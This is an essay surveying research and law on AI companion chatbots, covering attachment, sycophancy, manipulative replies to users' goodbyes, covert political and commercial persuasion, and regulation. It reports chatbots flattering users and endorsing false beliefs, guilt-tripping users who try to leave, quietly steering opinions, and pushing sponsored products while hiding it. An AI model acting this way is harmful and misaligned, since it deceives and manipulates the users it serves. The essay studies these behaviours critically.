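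Warmth can also make a chatbot less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and asked them factual and medical questions. The models' error rate rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and they became around 40% more likely to endorse a false belief the user expressed. When the user also mentioned feeling sad, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to about 12 points. Three of the same models, when retrained to sound colder instead, mostly did no worse than the originals. Most of the warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer might not notice the problem.

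This trade-off probably matters more for general-purpose assistants than for companion apps. A user who wants a tax question answered has a good reason to leave a charming assistant that gets it wrong, whereas someone talking to a fictional character on Character.AI mostly doesn't check whether its statements are accurate.

Developers can reduce sycophancy, but it seems to last longest in conversations where closeness matters most. Anthropic's study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude found sycophancy in 9% of such conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships, according to an extract on software developer Simon Willison's weblog.

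### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Companion apps can also try to keep users at the end of a conversation, because some say goodbye before leaving. Julian De Freitas, who led the experiments on loneliness, studied these farewells with Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot logs, then tested how six popular apps respond to them.

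GPT-4o played the user in the 1,200 farewells that their abstract calls "real". It exchanged four messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each answer was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
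| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The researchers tested each app equally often, regardless of how many people use it, so neither figure measures how often apps manipulate real users who say goodbye.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at something worth staying for, pressed the user to answer a question, or ignored the user's goodbye. In some, the companion claimed that it would be hurt if the user left ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). About one in eight of the manipulative replies described the companion physically holding the user back.

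It isn't clear how much of this the companies intended. Models trained on many novels may produce clingy lovers without instructions. But choosing replies by whether users answer them will tend to favour lines like "You're leaving already?", which are hard to ignore. Chai had published exactly this method, yet it had the lowest rate of such lines among the five, so the method doesn't necessarily produce many of them.

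To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. People who got a plain goodbye back stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's claim of an increase of "up to 14×" is based on the number of messages. This tactic kept people 82 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did, and the other four tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds.

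People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and one asked the chatbot, "Are you threatening me?"

The tactic didn't need closeness either. In another experiment, "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and neither is long enough to become deeply attached. The effect is much more like the end of a television episode than a friendship. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) predicts that strongly attached users will find it harder to leave a companion that seems distressed, because they would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them. That is plausible, but he leaves it for others to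 test.

The clingier tactics may also drive people away. The researchers showed each of 1,137 people one of these exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 when the companion begged the user not to leave and 74 when it grabbed the user by the arm. After "one more thing", the most effective tactic, the average was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. People might mind that tactic more after seeing it many times.

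A company should still hesitate to use the trick, because the extra time earns so little. At the top estimate of Character.AI's revenue, 2.8 cents an hour, an extra 82 seconds is worth about 0.06 cents. If the company loses one month of a $9.99 subscription because of the trick, the trick has to succeed more than 15,000 times to make up the loss. It would be worth much more if it made people likelier to return the next day, but the researchers didn't measure that.

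### Replika's users after February 2023

Evidence about attachment itself comes from what users do when a company changes or removes the chatbot they are attached to. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide, although subscribers had paid for it, and companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

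In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from January and February on Replika forums on Reddit. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 (0.1% of posts) before the update to 321 (3.3%) after it, and those mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and 40 of them linked the sadness to losing the companion entirely.

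Anyone might be angry at losing a feature they had paid for, so the researchers separately asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing their favourite app, but to mourn the companion more than any other technology in the survey. Only a pet scored higher. The participants came from Replika's forums, so they were probably fonder of it than most users.

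These results support the idea that attached users care about a chatbot's manner as well as its memory of them. They are weaker evidence about retention, because the researchers counted what people wrote and didn't know how many stopped using the chatbot. The refund requests suggest that attachment can also hurt a company, since the people most attached to a companion have the most reason to be angry when it changes.

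On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version. Newer users, who had never known the old companions, didn't get the option. This is consistent with Luka trying to keep its attached customers, although it may also have wanted to avoid paying refunds.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It received many requests from paying customers to bring the model back and did so within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments, said GPT-4o had felt "like a friend of my heart".

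Many users complained for reasons other than attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and classed 27% as showing a personal attachment to the model. Other users had built their work around it, thought it was more creative, or resented having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts and put nearly 10% under user rights and the governance of AI. De Freitas reports that the Replika change set off stronger expressions of loss than the switch to GPT-5 did. That fits with Replika being sold as a companion.

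When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o a second time, it didn't give way to users' protests. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could mean as many as 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

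The 0.1% figure understates how attached people were, because by then only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it themselves. If about one user in twelve was paying, as in late 2026, a little over 1% of subscribers used GPT-4o daily. Some people may also have been fond of GPT-4o but decided that its successor was good enough.

Still, this counts against the idea that attachment decides what a large assistant company does. Several hundred thousand people were returning daily to a particular model, many of them presumably devoted to it, and OpenAI retired it anyway. But OpenAI says their complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In effect, it bet that it could keep most of these customers by copying the old model's manner. It hasn't said how many cancelled, and ChatGPT was growing by hundreds of millions of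 users, so the losses wouldn't be visible in the total.

GPT-4o also remained available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Attachment to the model could therefore give a determined user a reason to leave ChatGPT for another product that used it.

### Attached users and keen users

Attached people seem to be heavier and more committed users. In a survey of 101 Replika users, those with lifetime subscriptions felt closer to their companions than those paying by the month or year. But people who loved the app from the start would be likely both to buy a lifetime subscription and to feel close to their companions later, so the survey doesn't show that attachment keeps people using it.

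Some surveys make the problem worse by counting use as part of attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for example, measures attachment partly by whether people spend more time with their companion than they intended. People who score as attached will then appear to use the app more almost by definition.

The experiments by Kirk and colleagues get around this because participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher, out of 100, on sadness when conversations ended. They also became more inclined to seek an AI's company in future. So keen users can't be the whole explanation, and a company can make people more attached through a chatbot's design. Giving the chatbot a memory may not be enough. Whether a chatbot could see earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable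 or helpful participants found it, though a month of short chats is a weak test of what two years of shared history would do.

But Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back, so they couldn't measure ordinary retention. Irvine and colleagues measured who returned to Chai but didn't ask how anyone felt. There is decent evidence that design can produce attachment and that it can raise retention, but not that attachment is what raises retention. To test this, a company could randomly assign new users a warmer or a more reserved companion of equal quality, measure their attachment after a month, and see who was still using the product after six months. A company with a large companion app could do this easily, and may already have done so privately.

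The evidence on companion apps as a whole doesn't suggest that attachment keeps most users for long. De Freitas and his colleagues describe the apps as having very long sessions but losing many of their users over time, which would be odd if most people who tried one became strongly attached. Probably a small group becomes deeply attached and stays for years, while most people enjoy the novelty and then leave.

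## Whether a chatbot people feel close to persuades and sells better

Even a small group of devoted users could be valuable to an advertiser or a political party if their chatbot could change their minds. Harari assumes it could, because he thinks a trusted friend persuades us better than almost anyone else. Since he first said so, researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade, but mostly with people who had just started talking to the chatbot.

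### Arguing with strangers

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a position out of 100 before and after, and were compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Averaged across versions of the chatbot, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points. In one of the experiments, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

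| What the researchers varied | Extra effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |
| Ten times more computing in the model's training | +1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |

Personal information added the least. The researchers gave some models the person's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party as well. No method added more than one point. The Danish professors' figure of 70% for matching messages to people came from an earlier study by Ben Tappin, David Rand and others. Tappin and Rand also worked on this study, in which the gain from personalisation was less than 5% of the average effect.

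Facts had a much larger effect. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks sympathetic questions and listens before making a case, is probably the closest to how a friend would persuade someone. It was one of the weaker approaches, and worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

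The software that picked replies worked much like Chai's, except that it chose the reply most likely to change the person's mind rather than keep the user writing. A companion app that already selects replies for engagement could therefore select them for persuasion instead, if it could measure whether people's opinions or purchases changed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the 56 debaters did, four of whom were world champions. But when the researchers limited a model to the speed and length of human messages, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In a test with real money, Claude raised donations to Save the Children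 by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

So a chatbot doesn't need to be close to people to change their minds, and Harari's 2023 description of intimacy as the most effective weapon looks doubtful for current chatbots. These experiments don't settle whether closeness would add anything, because knowing someone's age and party is far from being their friend. According to the 2026 paper, messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so an AI that persuades better than strangers do might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative.

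Closeness might also matter because it gets people to listen. Researchers paid these people to take part, and few people would sit through 37 claims about government policy for free. The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening could repeat its case before the effect wore off.

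### Making the chatbot warmer

The best evidence on closeness itself comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigned people a chatbot that either sought a relationship or avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. But these versions scored less than 3 points higher on a self-reported measure of reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on what it told them.

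What people discussed seemed to affect their reliance on the chatbot more than its manner did. People who discussed their emotions and personal lives scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month.

One result fits Harari's thesis better. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. Repeated friendly contact had changed what they believed, apparently without anyone trying to persuade them. But the belief was about AI, and these chatbots behaved as though they had feelings, so people were partly responding to what they had seen. Changing their views on an unrelated subject, such as tax, would be a bigger step.

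Warmth can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 British participants that experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and in some versions it also explained its points through the participant's job and hobbies. The neutral, untailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about the same.

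That experiment tried to make the chatbot warm with emojis and phrases like "Great question", which many people find irritating, and the city was invented, so participants had nothing at stake. Still, in every version, more than half of those who had approved the experts' budget went on to reject it. The plain chatbot was already so persuasive that warmth may not have been able to add much.

Some evidence points the other way. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had people talk with two AI agents, one arguing a case and the other listening alongside them. People changed their attitudes most when the listening agent was persuaded and the session had begun with an icebreaker. A few minutes of getting acquainted may therefore make AI agents more persuasive, although the effect is closer to peer pressure than to intimacy.

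### Whether familiarity is enough

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had neither. With all three versions, people felt a little closer to the chatbot after each session and became readier to take its advice. Memory didn't add to the closeness.

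After the first session, people were less ready to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the unpersonalised one. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the cause was probably the way its instructions made it talk.

Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, as Harari would expect, but either could have caused the other. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the week went on. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports that both warmth and competence make people feel closer to a chatbot. Good advice about a difficult brother may therefore make someone feel closer to the chatbot that gave it.

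The longest test of persuasion by a familiar chatbot is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, during which average trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation provided an opportunity.

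The eight weeks of hints had a tiny effect, 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. That conversation shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hints by about one.

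Most of the difference seems to come from how little persuasion the hints contained. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features to bring up the economy more often. The sentences that mentioned it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open argument. Even for people who did get the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

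People who already trusted the assistant shifted their views more than those who didn't, by 0.060 against 0.021, but a gap that size could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out that trust helps. Three months of paid use also isn't the same as attachment to a companion. A Character.AI user who chats for two hours a day would give a persuader far more opportunities, though perhaps few of them would involve economic policy. The result most weakens the idea that the owner of a popular assistant could quietly win an election by changing its instructions. To have much effect, the assistant would have to argue openly or often, which users would be more likely to notice.

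### Choosing a book

A chatbot has a better chance to persuade people when they are shopping, because they have asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

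| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format by itself made little difference. The chatbot persuaded shoppers by recommending the book in its own words, much as the Danish professors imagined a colleague recommending headphones, though these shoppers had no history with it. The models praised sponsored books, but making rival books unappealing, by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly, seemed to matter more.

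Linking a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes also went with higher sales. Knowing that someone loved *Wolf Hall* is useful for choosing their next novel but fairly useless for arguing about rail nationalisation, so this result conflicts less with the political experiments than it seems to. A chatbot with two years of a customer's conversations could have an advantage in selling because it has so much information about them, whether or not they are fond of it.

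The researchers also offered everyone $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Persuasion therefore changed which book people took but didn't make them value a book more. Publishers would then be taking sales from one another, although each would still pay to have its books recommended.

When the chatbot actively recommended a sponsored book instead of putting it first in a neutral list, the chance that someone chose it rose by about 34 percentage points. If a sale earns a publisher $3, that increase would be worth about $1.03 per buyer. A view of a labelled ad in ChatGPT costs 2.5 cents, at $25 per thousand. The comparison overstates the value of the chatbot's recommendation, because everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book and didn't have to pay for it. But it shows why a company might be tempted to let advertisers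 influence the chatbot's answers.

Most current models would probably promote a sponsored product if their operator encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 models in which most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative after a gentle nudge from the operator. The paper also tested simple defences that a user could type, such as asking for a comparison table. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two of OpenAI's. It works very well for anyone who thinks to use it, but people who see a chatbot as a friend may be less likely to ask it for a table.

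### Selling through a friend

A company that sells through a trusted chatbot risks losing that trust. In the book experiment, the researchers later told people which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. Among people a chatbot had actively persuaded, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by only about one point, which could have been chance. People seem to mind being persuaded by a chatbot more than being shown a rigged search page.

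Labels didn't have the same effect. People who saw "Sponsored" beside the books throughout still picked those books more than half the time, and were just as likely as the others to change their minds once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. A label shows which products are paid promotions, but not that the chatbot has been talking down the alternatives.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a fuller disclosure in political conversations. Some people saw only a label saying that the chatbot was AI, while others also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive, but few companies would volunteer that much information.

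Hiding the selling avoids some of the damage but reduces sales. When the models concealed their purpose, fewer people noticed, but the share choosing a sponsored book dropped by 20 points. Even restrained persuasion can put users off. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the covert version found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They didn't use it any less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week.

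Some people expect to feel this way about ads in chatbots. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in which more than a third of the comments about their concerns mentioned trust and objectivity. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and people often say they will leave a service over ads but then stay.

A simple calculation shows how much a company could afford to annoy its users. If income and departures stay steady, then before costs:

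value of a user = monthly income ÷ share of users who leave each month

Suppose a companion app earns $10 a month from each user and 5% of users leave every month, so the average user brings in $200 before leaving. Steering users' purchases brings in another $1 a month from each. If the share leaving then rises to 5.5%, or one extra departure per 200 users each month, the average user still brings in $200 and the company has gained nothing.

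Suppose only 1% of the app's most attached users leave each month, so each is worth $1,000. One extra departure per thousand of these users would cancel the gain from selling to them. The company therefore has the most to lose by selling to the people who trust it most. But they may also be the slowest to suspect the chatbot and the least willing to leave it, in which case the company could sell to them for a long time.

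Users might also keep talking to the chatbot but stop taking its advice about products. Most people have a friend or relative who sells something, and enjoy their company without buying it. If users treat chatbots that way, closeness would still keep people subscribed or bring them back to see ads, but it would be a poor way to sell the products a chatbot recommends.

A single large sale can be worth more to a company than keeping the user. A $2,000 commission on a pension or a loan, for example, is more than the company would earn from a user who would bring in $1,000 over time. Scammers who chat for months before asking for money reason in roughly the same way, and a company that expects to close soon has a similar incentive to take the immediate sale. But a large assistant company that expects years of subscriptions has good reason to keep ads in a labelled box, as OpenAI does, even though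 the book experiment suggests that placement alone sells far less than a recommendation.

### The missing experiment

Testing Harari's commercial claim would require an experiment that combines long-term attachment, purchases with people's own money and a comparison with ordinary advertising, and none seems to have been published. The book experiment gave people a realistic choice but lasted one session. Kirk and colleagues varied closeness over a month but sold nothing. Velez and colleagues' subjects used a familiar assistant but may not have felt attached to it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares the same ad in different places within the same answer, with and without a label, but it measures which version people prefer.

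The six-month trial of whether attachment keeps users, which would randomly assign people a warm or a reserved companion, could also test sales. At the end, the researchers would promote the same product to everyone. Half of each group would get a recommendation from their chatbot, and the rest would see a labelled ad. If Harari is right, the recommendation should outsell the ad by a wider margin among people with the warm companion. The researchers would also need to record how many people returned the product, how many took the chatbot's next suggestion and how many were still using the chatbot months later.

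Such a trial would have to be large. If 4% of people bought what the reserved companion recommended and 5% bought what the warm one recommended, the researchers would need about 6,700 people in each of those two groups to detect the difference reliably, and more to compare both with the ad. Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 in their whole month-long trial. The trial would also be hard to run ethically, because the researchers would eventually have to tell lonely people that a companion they had confided in for six months had been trying to sell them something.

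## Whether law will limit the sale of simulated intimacy

Harari's main remedy is a ban on AI that pretends to be human, which he compares to the ban on counterfeit money. In an October 2024 talk, whose transcript the Center for Humane Technology published, he said governments have punished counterfeiters for thousands of years because the financial system would collapse if they didn't. He thinks democracy would collapse similarly if citizens couldn't tell whether they were arguing with each other or with bots. Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail* (2023) shows how severe a penalty he wants. In the essay that Picciano reprints, he says nobody outlawed fake humans earlier because nobody could make them. He would welcome AI doctors and teachers if they identified themselves as AI.

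The comparison to forged money works well for propaganda bots and for scammers who pretend to have reached a wrong number, because they too depend on deception. But companion apps are more like toy money, which is legal because it doesn't fool anyone. Replika advertises itself as an AI companion, and Character.AI has long shown a reminder in its chats that everything the characters say is made up. Harari's ban would barely affect either business, although a Replika companion is one of his main examples of the danger.

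His other proposal, which would cover them, is to make companies liable for what their algorithms do, though not for what their users post. He would be very careful about censoring someone who posts a conspiracy theory, but he thinks the company should be liable if its algorithm picks that post out of millions and promotes it. He was talking about social media, but the case for liability is simpler with a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the reply. A company can also harm users who know they are talking to software.

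### Reminders to people who already know

Disclosure might still matter to companion apps if reminders weakened attachment. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. That experiment tested only a single reply, though, and Replika's users knew from the first day that they were talking to an AI and stayed anyway. Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day despite its reminder, though they might have stayed longer without it.

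The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them, so a reminder gives them no reason to stop. It may also make very isolated people lonelier. This is plausible, but they infer it from related research. A better test would randomly vary how often users of a companion app see a reminder, then compare their attachment after a few months.

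### California and New York

New York's companion law relies heavily on reminders. It has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Companies must tell users of every age that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a day would see only the first notice.

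*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) also requires companies to look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. A full year of maximum penalties would total about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month.

The law covers chatbots designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal conversation. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, efficiency or technical help, so ChatGPT may fall outside it. A companion app might also avoid the law if it stopped asking unprompted questions about users' feelings.

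California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a wider definition based on what a chatbot can do. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it is likely to cover some general-purpose assistants. But the law requires less disclosure to adults. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), companies must notify users only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an obviously artificial app may never have to notify adults. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

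California went much further in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these rules for users under 18, starting in July 2027:

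- By default, the chatbot can't use past conversations in new ones or send push notifications. Use stops after an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though 16- and 17-year-olds can go back to a stored conversation.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks.
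- The same duty covers requests for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going.
- Companies can't sell children's data or use personal information from their chats to target ads at them.

These rules regulate design. The third would probably cover a locked voice message like the one Muldoon and Parke described, if the chatbot sent it to a child as a condition of staying close.

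Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July, so California's protection for minors may be weaker for six months than it is now. The law also requires independent audits, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. All the companion apps together were earning about $600 million a year on phones in early 2026, so the exemption probably covers every company that sells only companionship.

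New York passed a second law in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), including ones that build emotional dependency (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*). A company that breaks the law could face fines or have to shut the chatbot down and destroy data.

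### Washington, Brussels, Beijing and Rome

Levy says Congress is doing little to regulate AI. The best-known federal proposal on companions is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to identify themselves as non-human to everyone else.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The inquiry doesn't restrict the companies, but Harari would probably approve of it, since he told the 2024 audience that before regulation "we need eyes so we know what to bite". The answers could show which metrics the companies' engineers are trying to raise, which is very hard for outsiders to learn.

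Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since February 2025, it has also banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits someone's age, disability or social situation, to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, and fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the threshold for harm is high, and a chatbot that persuades someone to stay another 82 seconds, or to choose a different novel, probably doesn't meet it.

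In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the broadest limits on design in draft rules. They would bar companies from designing chatbots to replace human companionship or make users emotionally dependent, even for adults. Chatbots couldn't obstruct users who wanted to leave and would have to remind them to pause after two hours. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The rules would affect apps such as MiniMax's Xingye.

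Italy used ordinary data protection law against Replika. Its regulator ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data in 2023. In 2025 it fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million because Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. The fine may have been about a third of what Replika's subscribers were paying per year at the time of the 2023 order. The decision does not make it illegal to sell companionship to adults.

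| Measure | Disclosure | Protection of minors | Limits on design | Product ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If users would be misled | Yes | Few | No |
| New York, 2025 law | To everyone | No special rules | Crisis referrals | No |
| California, Adam's Law | To minors | Yes | For minors | No |
| New York, 2026 law | No pretending to be human to minors | Yes | For minors | Possible as a penalty |
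| GUARD Act (proposed) | To everyone | Yes | Some | For minors |
| FTC inquiry | No | Studies it | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Unless obvious | Yes | Against harmful manipulation | Only of prohibited uses |
| China, 2025 draft | To everyone | Yes | For everyone | No |
| Italy, Replika | About use of data | Age checks | No | Halted use of Italians' data in 2023 |

### The deaths of Character.AI users

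Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, arguing that the app was a defective product that had drawn her son into a sexual and emotional relationship. Other families later sued too, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado.

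Character.AI argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to rule at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims about the app's design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death, and no higher court decided whether a chatbot's replies count as speech.

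The lawsuits still changed the business. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and end such chats for them by 25 November, though they could still make things like videos and stories with the characters. The company called these steps "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since the FTC inquiry had started the month before and SB 243 had just become law. But neither required Character.AI to go that far, and the lawsuits carried the threat of large damages.

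Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Levy reports, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. If they win, states may be able to protect adults from some of these harms without passing new laws.

### Who gets the chats

Character.AI's users talk to characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company went bankrupt, the assets for sale included that archive. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November 2026.

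Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their complaint as California's attorney general presented it. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some people had shared personal thoughts with characters posing as therapists, under a privacy policy stating that the company didn't sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed by then had existed for one day when the company picked it.

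The states seem to have won part of what they wanted. When Character.AI announced the winning bid in early December, it said the buyer would get users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

The low price of the whole app also suggests that what people confide isn't worth much by itself. But legal risk surely lowered the price, and a buyer free to use the chats for advertising might have paid more.

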